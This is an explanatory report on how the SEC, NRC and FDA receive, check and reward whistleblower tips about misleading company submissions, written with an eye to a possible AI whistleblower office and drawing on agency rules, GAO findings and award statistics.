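# Whistleblower Programs as a Source of Evidence for Regulators

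## Why regulators that rely on company filings also collect tips

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organization to someone with the power to act on it. A tip is information about possible wrongdoing or unsafe practice that a person volunteers to a regulator. Some regulators run whistleblower programs to encourage tips. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) define such a program as a central office that receives, processes and investigates tips and gives people a reason to come forward, such as money or protection.

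Three US agencies have long experience with tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and other uses of nuclear material, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. All three judge companies largely on the companies' own submissions, such as financial statements, reactor safety analyses, and trial data. Lawmakers have begun to ask AI developers for broadly similar safety reports, which is one reason to study how tips have worked elsewhere.

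The trouble with a submission is that the company runs the tests, keeps most of the raw records and chooses what to file.

### What regulators can see for themselves

The FDA depends on drug companies for test results. A company that wants to sell a drug tests it and sends the results to the agency's drug center, where physicians, statisticians and chemists review them. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the center does not test drugs itself, although it does some limited research. The underlying patient records stay with the company, its contractors and the hospitals that took part in the trials.

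FDA inspectors visit trial sites and compare the records there with what the company filed, but they reach few of the sites. *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, states that one application for a brand-name drug can draw on dozens or hundreds of clinical investigators, the physicians who run a trial at each site. FDA reviewers generally pick three to five of them for a visit, and no law or regulation requires the agency to inspect any. The report also shows that the agency's inspections of clinical research fell from 976 in fiscal year 2017 to 537 in 2022, which officials attributed to the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. Inspections that support the review of an application usually take place after the research is over.

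The SEC is even further removed from the underlying facts. Its staff read company filings selectively, although the law requires them to give each reporting company some level of review at least once every three years. A review can cover a whole filing or a single item. If something seems wrong or lacking in detail, the staff write to the company, which replies with an explanation or an amended filing. They are therefore checking the company's account largely against further statements from the company. Outside auditors also examine the annual accounts, but the company pays them. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) warns that a staff review does not guarantee complete or accurate disclosure.

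The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closest to checking everything itself, because two resident inspectors work at each operating nuclear plant, but even they check only samples. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025), inspectors look at a cross section of plant activities, chosen by risk, and each procedure sets a minimum number of samples. In March 2026 the commission voted for a leaner program. Together with changes from 2025 and others still at the proposal stage, it cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commission reasoned that plants have improved over 25 years and that many inspections found very little. That may well be right, but the cuts still leave the agency relying more on what operators tell it.

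An employee who works on a system every day can observe it directly instead of relying on samples. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* accordingly describes the knowledge and experience of nuclear workers as "the first line of defense against accidents." The agency calls a tip an allegation, meaning an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy in regulated activity.

### Four ways a submission can mislead

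A regulator can come away from a submission with a false picture for quite different reasons:

- The company falsifies data. By July 1991 the FDA had found that eleven makers of generic drugs had done this in their applications, as it recorded in the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991).
- The company omits results. Suppose it runs three trials of a drug and files only the two that went well.
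- The description no longer matches practice. Suppose a factory changes how it makes a drug while the approved application still describes the old process.
- The company makes an honest error. Suppose a clerk records a patient's heart attack under the placebo group when the patient was taking the drug.

Falsified data usually leave a mismatch between the hospital's records and the company's filing, which an inspector who visits the right hospital can find. But if one site in 100 is bad and inspectors visit five at random, they have only a 5% chance of visiting the bad one. The FDA does better than random because it ranks clinical investigators on 23 attributes before choosing which to inspect. According to GAO, one of those attributes is whether anyone has complained about the investigator. A tip can therefore change where inspectors go even when it proves nothing by itself.

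Omitted results are harder to detect because the file contains nothing about them to compare with other records. The regulator has to learn that the missing trial exists. It helps that companies must generally notify the FDA before they start testing a new drug on people in the United States, but a company that runs its trials entirely abroad need not do so. Someone who worked on the missing trial can tell the regulator about it.

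A filing may be accurate when a company submits it but become inaccurate as the company's practices change. The people who run the process see the change before anyone else. The FDA expects a company caught in wrongdoing to search for differences between the manufacturing conditions in its approved applications and those in actual production.

Whistleblower programs can miss honest errors, because employees can't report a mistake that none of them has noticed. An outside inspector might still catch it. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC staffer told CNN, in a report that the television station KEYT carried. Regulators therefore have good reason not to treat tips as a cheap replacement for inspection. If an employee later spots the mistake and managers decide not to correct the filing, the employee can report it.

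### The duty to be accurate

An insider's complaint carries more weight if the misleading filing breaks a rule. The NRC has the clearest such rule, section 50.9 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.9). The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires whatever a license holder or applicant gives the commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". "Complete" covers omissions, "accurate" covers falsehoods and mistakes, and "material" excludes errors too small to bear on a regulator's decision. The rule doesn't mention intent. It also covers records that the company must keep but never sends to the NRC, so a false entry in a plant's required logbook is a violation.

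The same rule requires companies to tell the NRC within two working days about information with a significant implication for public health and safety. A company violates this part only if it has identified the information as significant and fails to report it. If managers reached that conclusion but don't admit it, an engineer who can show that they did has evidence that an inspector would struggle to find. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's continuously updated text of its rules, still included Section 50.9 under *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, along with separate sections on deliberate misconduct and employee protection. The NRC's newer licensing rules, Part 53, contain the same duty.

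The federal drug statute lets the FDA withdraw its approval of a drug if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), issued after the generic-drug scandal, sets out how the agency would use its powers. When a pattern of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about a company's data, reviewers ordinarily delay the scientific review until they establish whether the data are reliable. If fraud has made the data unreliable, the FDA intends to refuse or withdraw approval even if the company offers replacement data, and the company has to submit a new application. The agency publishes a list of the firms it has notified of such steps.

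The policy is not binding; it guides FDA managers in using powers they already have. The agency can question a company's data without proving intent, since a pattern of careless errors on important matters can be enough. In most cases where the FDA found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, further investigation turned up more in others. A good tip about one application can therefore lead the agency to problems in the firm's other applications.

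The SEC considers the company and those who help prepare a filing responsible for complete and accurate disclosure. According to LawCast's *Responding to SEC Comments* (2016), staff who have material concerns about a filing's accuracy may refer it to the agency's Division of Enforcement, with the antifraud provisions of securities law in mind. The best known of these provisions, Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, as well as omissions of material fact that make the rest misleading.

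If a company has no duty to report accurately, an insider can convince a regulator that a report is misleading without showing that anyone broke a rule. A vague rule has a similar effect in an example from GAO. An FDA inspector may find that a clinical investigator applies the study's protocol, its written plan, inconsistently. If the protocol is vague enough to allow that, the FDA does not count it as a deficiency when it grades the inspection, although reviewers can still throw out the data. When a company does have a duty of accuracy, a misleading filing is itself a violation, even if the conduct behind it was legal. For example, a company may be allowed to change a procedure but would violate that duty by telling the regulator that it still uses the old one.

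### From knowledge to confirmed evidence

A tip can expose a misleading submission only if somebody knows about the problem and reports it, and the regulator reads the report and acts on it. The regulator then has to confirm the claim through a check such as an inspection, a records search or an interview, because until then it has only one person's word.

The chance of getting all the way through is a product:

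detection = K × R × A × C

K is the chance that somebody knows, R is the chance that at least one person who knows reports it, A is the chance that the regulator acts on that report, and C is the chance that a check then confirms it. Each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

As an invented example, if K, A and C are each 90% and R is 20%, detection is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 15%. If R were also 90%, detection would be 66%. Detection can never be higher than the lowest of the four rates, and spending money to improve the others adds little. Raising C from 90% to 100% lifts detection only to 16%, while doubling R to 40% lifts it to 29%.

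A tip is more likely when several people know about the misconduct. If five people each have a 20% chance of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and detection rises to 49%. But their decisions are probably not fully independent, because colleagues share a boss and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. If all five would keep quiet for the same reason, a tip is not much more likely than if only one person knew.

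The links also affect each other. Beri and Baker divide a program's work into attracting tips and processing them, and they argue that processing tips well attracts more of them later. Suppose an agency loses staff and A falls by half, to 45%. If people hear about this and R also halves, detection drops from 15% to under 4%.

Real values for these probabilities are hard to find. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020, and found that at least 90% fully understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But their sample includes only people whose tips succeeded, so it cannot show how many others dropped out earlier in the chain.

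Regulators need staff and judgment to act on a report. GAO found that the FDA's drug center receives about 600 to 800 referrals a year about clinical research, most of them required reports from the ethics boards that oversee trials. The referrals also include tips from whistleblowers. Officials decide case by case whether an account is credible and whether it warrants a for-cause inspection, which is one prompted by a specific suspicion. These inspections made up an estimated 13% of the FDA's clinical research inspections between fiscal year 2012 and March 2023.

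Whether a check can confirm a claim depends partly on the person who makes it. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* asks people to be specific and to come forward soon after the event, because documents get harder to retrieve and memories fade. An inspector can do very little with the claim that "the test reports are unreliable" unless it comes with details such as a date, a pump and the name of a file.

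### Rewards, protections and ways of reporting

Programs try to encourage people to report by offering awards, protections or both. An award is money for the whistleblower, usually a share of the sanctions that a regulator collects because of the tip; at the SEC the share is 10–30%. Protections include secrecy about who reported and laws against retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, harassment or other harm to someone because they reported a concern. Money was a factor in 27% of Beri and Baker's cases, even though it was rarely offered, and fear of retaliation weighed against reporting in over 40%.

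A ban on retaliation may also fail to repair the harm. The NRC can take enforcement action against an employer that punishes a worker for raising safety concerns, but it cannot restore the worker's job or lost pay. The worker has to go to the Department of Labor for that.

Internal reporting means telling someone inside the organization, such as a manager or a compliance office. External reporting means telling someone outside it, such as a regulator, a journalist or a legislator. Only reports to a regulator count as tips here. The NRC encourages workers to try their employer first, on the grounds that the employer is responsible for safety and can usually fix problems fastest. That seems right for an honest error, but it is riskier for deliberate falsification because an internal report can warn the people who control the records. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first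 reported internally, but more than 80% had reported externally by their last report.

The sender of an anonymous tip does not give the regulator a name, whereas with a confidential tip the regulator knows the name and undertakes to keep it from others. People often confuse the two. The NRC accepts anonymous concerns and gives them the same type of review, but it prefers a name and telephone number so that staff can ask further questions. Anonymity may therefore make people more likely to report but their reports less likely to be confirmed. Anonymous callers may still be identifiable, because many NRC telephones display the caller's number and staff may write it down. If only three people at a plant knew about a faulty test, the content of the tip may also reveal who sent it. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, but that figure is probably not representative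 of whistleblowers in general, because people who stay anonymous seldom end up on lists of famous cases.

Confidentiality has limits. The NRC normally shares a source's name only with the few staff who need it, and it can also grant someone formal status as a confidential source under an agreement. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2016), only senior officials or the commission itself can decide to release the name of a source with that status. The NRC can release anyone else's name for reasons that include an urgent safety problem, a court order, a freedom of information request it must honor, and the needs of an investigation into wrongdoing. A worker who wants the NRC to investigate their own dismissal has to give up secrecy altogether, because an investigator cannot ask a company why it fired someone without naming them.

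## How the three programs handle a tip

Of the three agencies, only the SEC pays people for tips. The NRC normally writes back to explain what it found. The FDA has no single program, and a drug-company employee who wants money for what they know usually has to sue.

### The SEC pays a share of what it collects

Congress set up the SEC's award program in 2010 by adding Section 21F (15 U.S.C. 78u–6) to the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC must pay an award to a person who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, known as a covered action. Companies cannot apply. Awards in each case must total 10–30% of the money collected, and if there are several whistleblowers, they share that percentage.

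"Voluntarily" means the person came forward before a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress asked them about the same subject. If the SEC writes to a bookkeeper on Monday about her employer's sales figures and she first reports those figures on Tuesday, she is too late for an award, however useful her information is.

Information counts as original if it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it from someone else. Outsiders can qualify by analyzing public documents, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), but their analysis must reveal something important that isn't apparent from the documents.

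The program also excludes some people who are quite likely to know when a filing is misleading. The law bars some outside auditors. Officers and directors, with some exceptions, cannot claim an award for information they learned from another person or through the company's internal reporting system. An accountant who saw a false entry therefore has a better chance of an award than an executive who heard about it afterwards.

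A tip "leads to" an action if it causes the SEC to open or reopen an investigation, or to pursue a new line of inquiry, and the resulting case is based at least partly on the conduct the person described. A tip about something the SEC is already investigating can also qualify if it contributes significantly to the success of the case. Employees can also get credit for what their company tells the SEC if their internal report prompted it and they go to the SEC themselves within 120 days.

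A person files a tip through the SEC's online portal or on a paper form and signs a declaration under penalty of perjury. Telling a newspaper or a different agency does not count as filing. According to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024), someone who wants to stay anonymous and still be eligible for an award needs a lawyer, whose contact details go to the SEC in place of their own. The lawyer keeps the whistleblower's signed form, and the whistleblower must give the SEC their name before it pays. SEC staff can put further questions to the lawyer, which removes one of the main drawbacks of anonymous tips. But lawyers who work for a share of the award may turn down a case that looks small.

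The SEC keeps whistleblowers' names confidential whether or not they ask for anonymity. Unlike the NRC, it does not release the names in response to freedom of information requests. It may still have to identify a whistleblower to a defendant in a public proceeding, and it can share the information with prosecutors and other regulators.

Staff in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence examine each tip and decide which ones deserve more work. They have to be selective because the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025. Promising tips go to an enforcement group or to the staff on an existing case. A tip is more likely to be passed on if it names the people involved, describes particular transactions or points to internal documents. A tip can also prompt staff to review a company's filings, which is probably the most direct way for it to expose a misleading submission.

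After that, the whistleblower may hear nothing for a long time, because the SEC does not normally confirm that an investigation exists. The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* (2017) says this protects the investigation and people who may turn out to have done nothing wrong. When the SEC wins a covered action, it posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip helped has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff who have worked with a whistleblower may alert them as a courtesy, but the whistleblower alone is responsible for applying in time.

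The Bloomberg Law opinion article *Being a Whistleblower Is Hard Enough. SEC Policies Make It Harder* argues that this silence causes needless stress and uncertainty. The criticism seems fair, at least for the last stage. Secrecy makes sense while an investigation is open, but once the SEC has announced a case, it has much less reason not to tell a known whistleblower that the 90 days have started.

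If the SEC refuses an award, the whistleblower can appeal to a federal appeals court within 30 days. They can't appeal the size of an award within the 10–30% range.

The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, a Treasury account. The fund receives sanctions that the SEC collects and does not distribute to victims, unless its balance is already above $300 million. The SEC therefore does not need Congress to fund each award, and awards do not normally reduce what victims get back. If the fund runs short, the SEC makes up the difference from the sanctions in the same case. The fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

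A whistleblower gets no money from a fine that the company never pays. In one case from fiscal year 2025, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified key witnesses and helped them prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not collected any money when it issued its final order.

### How the SEC sets the percentage

The SEC first calculates the largest award the law would allow, 30% of the money collected. If that is $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC presumes that it should pay the full 30%. Rule 21F-6, listed in the eCFR as *Criteria for determining amount of award*, sets out this procedure.

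Suppose the SEC collects $12 million because of a tip. The maximum award is $3.6 million, so the presumption can apply, and if it does, the whistleblower gets the maximum. Without the presumption, the award could be as low as $1.2 million.

If the SEC collects $40 million, the presumption does not apply, and the award can be anywhere from $4 million to $12 million, depending on how the SEC weighs the factors in the rule. The SEC may raise an award because the dollar amount looks too small, but it may not lower one for being too large.

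Several things can defeat the presumption even in a small case:

- The whistleblower took part in the violation or interfered with the company's internal compliance system.
- The whistleblower waited unreasonably long to report. The SEC can excuse this in limited circumstances.
- The whistleblower gave only limited assistance.
- The SEC decides that a maximum award would be contrary to the public interest, the protection of investors or the aims of the program.
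- The SEC expects to collect enough later to push the maximum over $5 million. If it has collected $12 million and expects another $20 million, the maximum will be $9.6 million.

Because of the $5 million limit, a whistleblower's award can fall when the amount collected rises above about $16.7 million. With $16 million collected, the presumption gives the whistleblower the maximum 30%, or $4.8 million. With $17 million collected, the maximum is $5.1 million, so the presumption no longer applies. If the SEC then awards 20%, the whistleblower gets $3.4 million, $1.4 million less than in the smaller case. The SEC could still award 30%, but the whistleblower can't count on it.

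Four factors can raise the award percentage. The first is the significance of the information, which the SEC describes as critical. When it divides an award between several people, it often looks at whose information mattered most and who came forward first. The second is how much the whistleblower helped, for instance by explaining transactions or finding witnesses, along with any unusual hardship they suffered as a result. The third is the SEC's interest in enforcement, which may be high if a fraud is still harming investors or if parts of it took place abroad, where evidence is harder to get. The fourth is reporting through the company's internal system, which is optional.

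The percentage can fall if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, waited unreasonably long to report it, or interfered with internal compliance. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement. A person who took part in a fraud can therefore still receive an award, unless a court convicts them of a related crime. Paying participants is uncomfortable, but the people who helped falsify a document often know the most about it.

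An employee who waits for the company to investigate before going to the SEC loses time. The rule reduces this disadvantage by letting the SEC consider how promptly the employee reported internally.

The more serious limitation is that awards depend on sanctions. If a tip leads a company to correct a misleading filing and the SEC imposes no penalty, the whistleblower gets no award, even though investors now have accurate information.

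### The NRC investigates and writes back

The NRC pays no awards, but it can cover the travel costs of someone who needs to come to its offices for an interview. It sets out its procedure in Management Directive 8.8, last revised in January 2024.

Any NRC employee can receive an allegation, and the agency sets no minimum level of seriousness or proof. People can call, write or speak to someone in person. Staff also treat claims they find in newspapers or on social media as allegations. They do not accept anything "off the record", and they warn people that the agency will act on whatever it hears.

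The NRC employee who receives the allegation should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five days. An allegation review board normally meets within 30 days of the tip, or as soon as possible if there is an urgent safety problem. The board consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other person from the office responsible. A lawyer and a member of the Office of Investigations should also attend if the allegation involves retaliation or possible wrongdoing, which the NRC defines as a violation that is deliberate or shows careless disregard for the rules.

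The board judges how much each concern matters for safety and decides how to check it. Suppose an engineer reports that nobody did a required pump test and that her manager signed the record anyway. The board could send an inspector to examine the pump and its records, and ask the Office of Investigations to find out whether the manager lied. If the office confirms deliberate wrongdoing, it informs the Justice Department, which can consider a criminal case.

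The NRC also normally sends the person a letter within 30 days that restates their concerns, so they can correct any misunderstanding before an inspector looks into the wrong problem. If a technical question is still open after six months, the board generally meets again, and then about every four months.

The NRC handles retaliation complaints differently. If a worker makes a plausible initial case, the agency offers mediation with the employer before any investigation. If the two sides settle and NRC lawyers find that the agreement does not unlawfully restrict the worker from raising concerns, the NRC does not investigate the retaliation or take enforcement action over it. It still looks into the underlying safety concern if the worker says the company has not dealt with it adequately.

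### Asking the accused company to investigate

The board's most controversial option is to ask the licensee, the company that holds the NRC license, to investigate the allegation and report back. Under Directive 8.8, staff are to request information from the licensee "whenever possible and appropriate".

POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to this practice in a letter it sent the NRC after a panel discussion in February 2009. The directive at that time told staff to refer as many allegations as possible to licensees. POGO wanted them to refer as few as possible, and it gave five reasons:

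- People go to the NRC because they want the NRC to act. Many have already tried their employer, or are afraid to.
- A company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management.
- The NRC can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, which a company can't do.
- Many security guards believed that the NRC was in the companies' pocket, and independent investigations would help to change their minds.
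- The NRC can largely avoid exposing a source to the company if it investigates by itself.

POGO accepted that the company has to be involved when there is an immediate danger, and that its own proposal would require more NRC staff and money. It also pointed to the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where the NRC did not follow a source's advice to make a surprise visit to check on guards who were sleeping at work. Later, in the November 2010 version of the directive, the NRC cited a senior panel's review of how it had handled allegations about inattentive security officers.

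The NRC defends referral much as it defends its advice to try the employer first, saying that the company is responsible for safety and can act quickly. The agency also learns something about how the company treats employee concerns.

The current directive meets part of POGO's objection. Unless there is an urgent safety problem, staff generally do not ask the licensee if:

- the request would reveal who made the allegation, and that person has not accepted the risk;
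- the request could compromise an investigation or inspection;
- the allegation concerns senior managers or the people who would normally receive the request;
- the allegation came from a state or federal agency that does not want the NRC to share it.

The NRC should make a reasonable effort to tell a known source before it contacts the company. The board considers the source's view and how well the company has answered past requests.

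When the NRC does ask a company about a tip, it expects the company to use qualified and independent reviewers. The company also has to justify how many people it interviewed and how many records or pieces of equipment it checked. NRC staff then review the answer and should verify some of it by other means. They can inspect the equipment themselves or do a lighter check, such as confirming that a procedure mentioned in the answer exists and applies. The lighter check would probably catch a careless answer but might miss a dishonest one.

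The rules are stricter for suspected wrongdoing. Staff should normally consult the Office of Investigations before they give the company information, and they should usually seek more detail from the source, inspections or investigators before they send a request. This lowers the risk of warning the people who control the records, but only if the board recognizes the possible wrongdoing. A false test record can look like a clerical error at first, and the NRC might then send the question to the department that falsified it.

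POGO's argument is therefore still persuasive for any allegation that could involve deception, even if nobody has alleged deception yet. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations for 2024, typically with one to three concerns each, so workload is a weaker excuse than it might appear. The NRC could plausibly check more allegations itself, although its specialists would have less time for other work.

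### What the NRC tells the source and the company

At the end, the NRC sends a closing letter to any source whose name and address it knows. The letter explains what the staff did and concluded about each concern. If the company investigated, the letter also describes the company's findings and how the NRC checked them. The source can then point out anything the NRC missed. If the case is unusually delayed, the source should also get an update at least every 180 days.

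The NRC calls an allegation substantiated when it confirms at least one of the concerns in it. An unsubstantiated allegation may still be true. If a worker correctly reports that a gauge was broken, but the gauge had no bearing on safety and no rule required it to work, the NRC acknowledges the fact and records the concern as unsubstantiated. The NRC can also close a concern because it lacked enough information to decide.

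If a tip concerns a security weakness that might affect many plants, the letter only repeats the concern, since an explanation could help an attacker. If the NRC plans enforcement action, the source normally has to wait until the company has heard the result. An anonymous source gets no letter but can call the NRC later for news, using a code phrase agreed in advance or a detail only the source would know to prove they are the same person. Sources who give their names may not always have received the promised letter either. POGO wrote in 2009 that it was still hearing from people who had never had an answer.

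The NRC protects sources partly by not revealing that it received an allegation. Inspectors raise the relevant issues without mentioning a tip, and a regional administrator or office director must approve telling a company that an inspection is connected with one. The NRC will normally neither confirm nor deny that a particular person is a source.

The NRC also tells the resident inspectors at a plant about open allegations there, generally without naming the people who made them. The inspectors can then watch for related evidence during their ordinary rounds, so a tip can be useful before anyone formally investigates it.

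### The FDA's separate channels

The FDA takes tips through several offices, depending on the product and the kind of misconduct. Complaints about a clinical trial go to the center that regulates the product, so a nurse who sees a doctor invent patient visits in a drug trial would write to the drug center. The device center has its own process for "allegations of regulatory misconduct", such as selling a device without the required clearance or failing to report injuries. It accepts anonymous reports. Suspected crimes, including fraud in an application, go to the Office of Criminal Investigations, whose agents can conduct searches and make arrests.

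This arrangement sends complaints to people who know the product. But an employee may not know which office to choose, especially if the same conduct could be both a breach of trial rules and a crime. Offices can pass complaints to one another, though that adds another point where a complaint can get stuck.

If a complaint leads the drug center to request a for-cause inspection, a separate field office carries it out. GAO's *Clinical Research* (2024) found that about 100 inspectors did this work. New recruits can need up to a year before they can inspect on their own. For one common type of inspection, the FDA missed the requested deadline about 30% of the time between fiscal year 2018 and July 2023, so even a convincing tip may have to wait.

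An inspection may also find a problem without leading to action. From fiscal year 2012 through 2020, the FDA classified only 3% of its clinical research inspections as finding deficiencies serious enough to warrant regulatory action. Inspectors told GAO they were frustrated that problems they found, such as failures to follow the protocol, did not receive more serious classifications, though the low rate could also mean that most research is sound.

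Gaps in the rules explain some of this. Companies that want to sell a generic drug typically have to show that the body absorbs it in the same way as the brand-name version. When GAO reported, the regulations for these studies did not require researchers to follow the study protocol and lacked some basic record-keeping requirements. The FDA had started to revise them. Under such rules, even a true tip that a laboratory ignored its protocol could leave the FDA with little to cite.

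The federal drug statute has no counterpart to Section 21F, and the FDA appears to have had no award program of its own as of late 2026. Drug industry whistleblowers who have received large sums have generally received them through the courts.

### How a qui tam suit can pay a drug-industry whistleblower

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly causes the government to pay a false claim. A private person can file a suit under the act on the government's behalf, called a qui tam suit, and keep part of any money recovered. Drug companies are often sued under the act because Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, buy so many drugs.

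The whistleblower's lawyer files the complaint in federal court under seal, so the company does not see it, and gives the Justice Department a copy and the evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, but courts often extend it, sometimes for years. Meanwhile the department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone, although the government can still ask the court to dismiss the case. A company that loses owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim.

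The whistleblower's share is normally 15–25% if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it does not. On a recovery of $40 million, that is $6–10 million with the government and $10–12 million without it, compared with $4–12 million under the SEC program. The share is higher without the government because the whistleblower does more work and runs a greater risk of losing. A court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and anyone convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing.

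A qui tam suit is hard to use against misleading submissions because a lie to the FDA is not in itself a claim for payment. If a company hides a failed trial and the FDA rejects the drug anyway, the government has bought nothing and has no money to recover. A whistleblower can therefore be paid only after the government has spent money on the product, but a warning would be most valuable earlier, during the FDA's review.

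Courts have disagreed about whether fraud on the FDA can support such a suit. In *D'Agostino v. ev3* (2016), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, rejected a claim that a company had misled the FDA to get a device approved. The court reasoned that the FDA had left the approval in place after learning of the accusations. In *Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let two former employees proceed with a claim that Gilead had used ingredients from an unapproved factory and concealed this from the FDA. It was less willing to treat continued approval as decisive, since the agency may have other reasons to keep a drug on the market. The Ninth Circuit's view seems more realistic when patients depend on a drug. Still, the Justice Department later said it would ask the court to dismiss *Campie*, partly because the lawsuit would burden the FDA with demands for documents.

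The constitutionality of qui tam suits is also in dispute. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that they unlawfully let private people exercise the government's powers, although appeals courts had previously upheld them. The losing side appealed the ruling.

If the drug company sells shares to the public, an employee may also be able to seek an award from the SEC, whose program covers false statements to investors. A company that misleads the FDA about a trial may well have told its investors the same thing. The employee would not have to show that the government bought the drug to seek an SEC award.

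### The programs compared

| | SEC | NRC | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10–30% of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | None | None from the FDA; a qui tam suit normally pays 15–30% of the recovery |
| Anonymity | Available, but an anonymous tipster needs a lawyer to be eligible for an award | Available, but the tipster gets no closing letter | Available for some tips; a qui tam plaintiff's name usually becomes public |
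| Who investigates | SEC enforcement staff | NRC inspectors, technical staff or investigators, or the licensee at the NRC's request | FDA inspectors or criminal investigators; the Justice Department in a qui tam suit |
| Feedback to the tipster | Little; the tipster has to watch for a public notice and apply within 90 days | A letter that restates the concerns, updates if there are long delays, and a closing letter with findings | Usually little; a qui tam plaintiff is a party to the case and learns the result |

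## What the programs' own records show

The SEC and the NRC publish annual figures on the tips they receive. For the FDA, the most useful published figures are on the inspections it uses to check tips. All of these figures need careful interpretation.

### A few large awards drive the SEC's totals

The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. This was the program's third-highest annual total, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and two people shared about $98 million of it. The total fell to just over $60 million for 48 people in fiscal year 2025. It rose to more than $158 million across 65 awards in fiscal year 2026, according to Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, a law firm's summary of the SEC's November 16, 2026 report. The fiscal year 2023 total was $600 million,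 according to Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Number of awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The awards behind the 2026 average varied widely. By August 10, Wang had counted single awards of $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, which together make up almost half of the full-year total. Fourteen people had received less than $500,000 each.

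The figures in Wang's article contradict its headline, which calls the average award a historic low. At that point the SEC had awarded $88 million to 27 people, or about $3.3 million each, well above the 2025 average. The typical award may still have shrunk, since Wang puts the median below $500,000, but the article gives no medians for earlier years to compare it with.

Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards defeat the purpose of the program because large ones bring in senior executives. He may be right about executives, who have a lot to lose. But a small award can still be the most the SEC is allowed to pay. If it collects $1.6 million in a case and pays the maximum 30%, the whistleblower gets $480,000.

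Figures for part of a year can be badly misleading. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. If Wang's count and the full-year total are both right, the SEC made about 38 awards, worth some $70 million, in the last seven weeks of the year.

Denials seem to have become more common. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) put them at roughly 58% of award decisions in 2022 and 75% in 2023. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculated that the SEC granted about 35% of claims in 2024 and 16% in 2025, which implies denial rates of 65% and 84%. The two sources may count slightly differently, so small differences between years mean little.

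The SEC can deny a whistleblower award even when the tip was accurate. It denied awards to 275 people in fiscal year 2025, and one of the reasons it lists is that the enforcement staff on the case never received the information or never used it. A denial can therefore mean that nobody forwarded a person's accurate documents, or that the person sent a rumor about a different company.

### Two people sent almost half the tips

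Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 whistleblower tips that the SEC received in fiscal year 2025, and over 14,000 of the 24,980 it received the year before. In 2021, the SEC received roughly 12,000 tips in total.

The raw total rose by 8% between the two years, which understates the growth in tips from everyone else. Excluding those two people, the number of tips rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000, an increase of more than a third. If the same two people had started a year later, the raw total would have greatly overstated the growth.

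The two prolific senders may also distort the breakdown by subject. In 2025, whistleblowers classified 28% of tips as market manipulation, 27% as offering fraud (deceit in selling an investment) and 11% as corporate disclosures and financials. The last category is the closest to a misleading submission and accounts for about 3,000 of the 27,000 tips. If none of those came from the two senders, the category makes up about 20% of everyone else's tips. The SEC does not state which categories the two people chose.

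The SEC can permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. As the SEC describes it, this power concerns award claims, so it would not apply to a person who sends thousands of tips but never asks for money.

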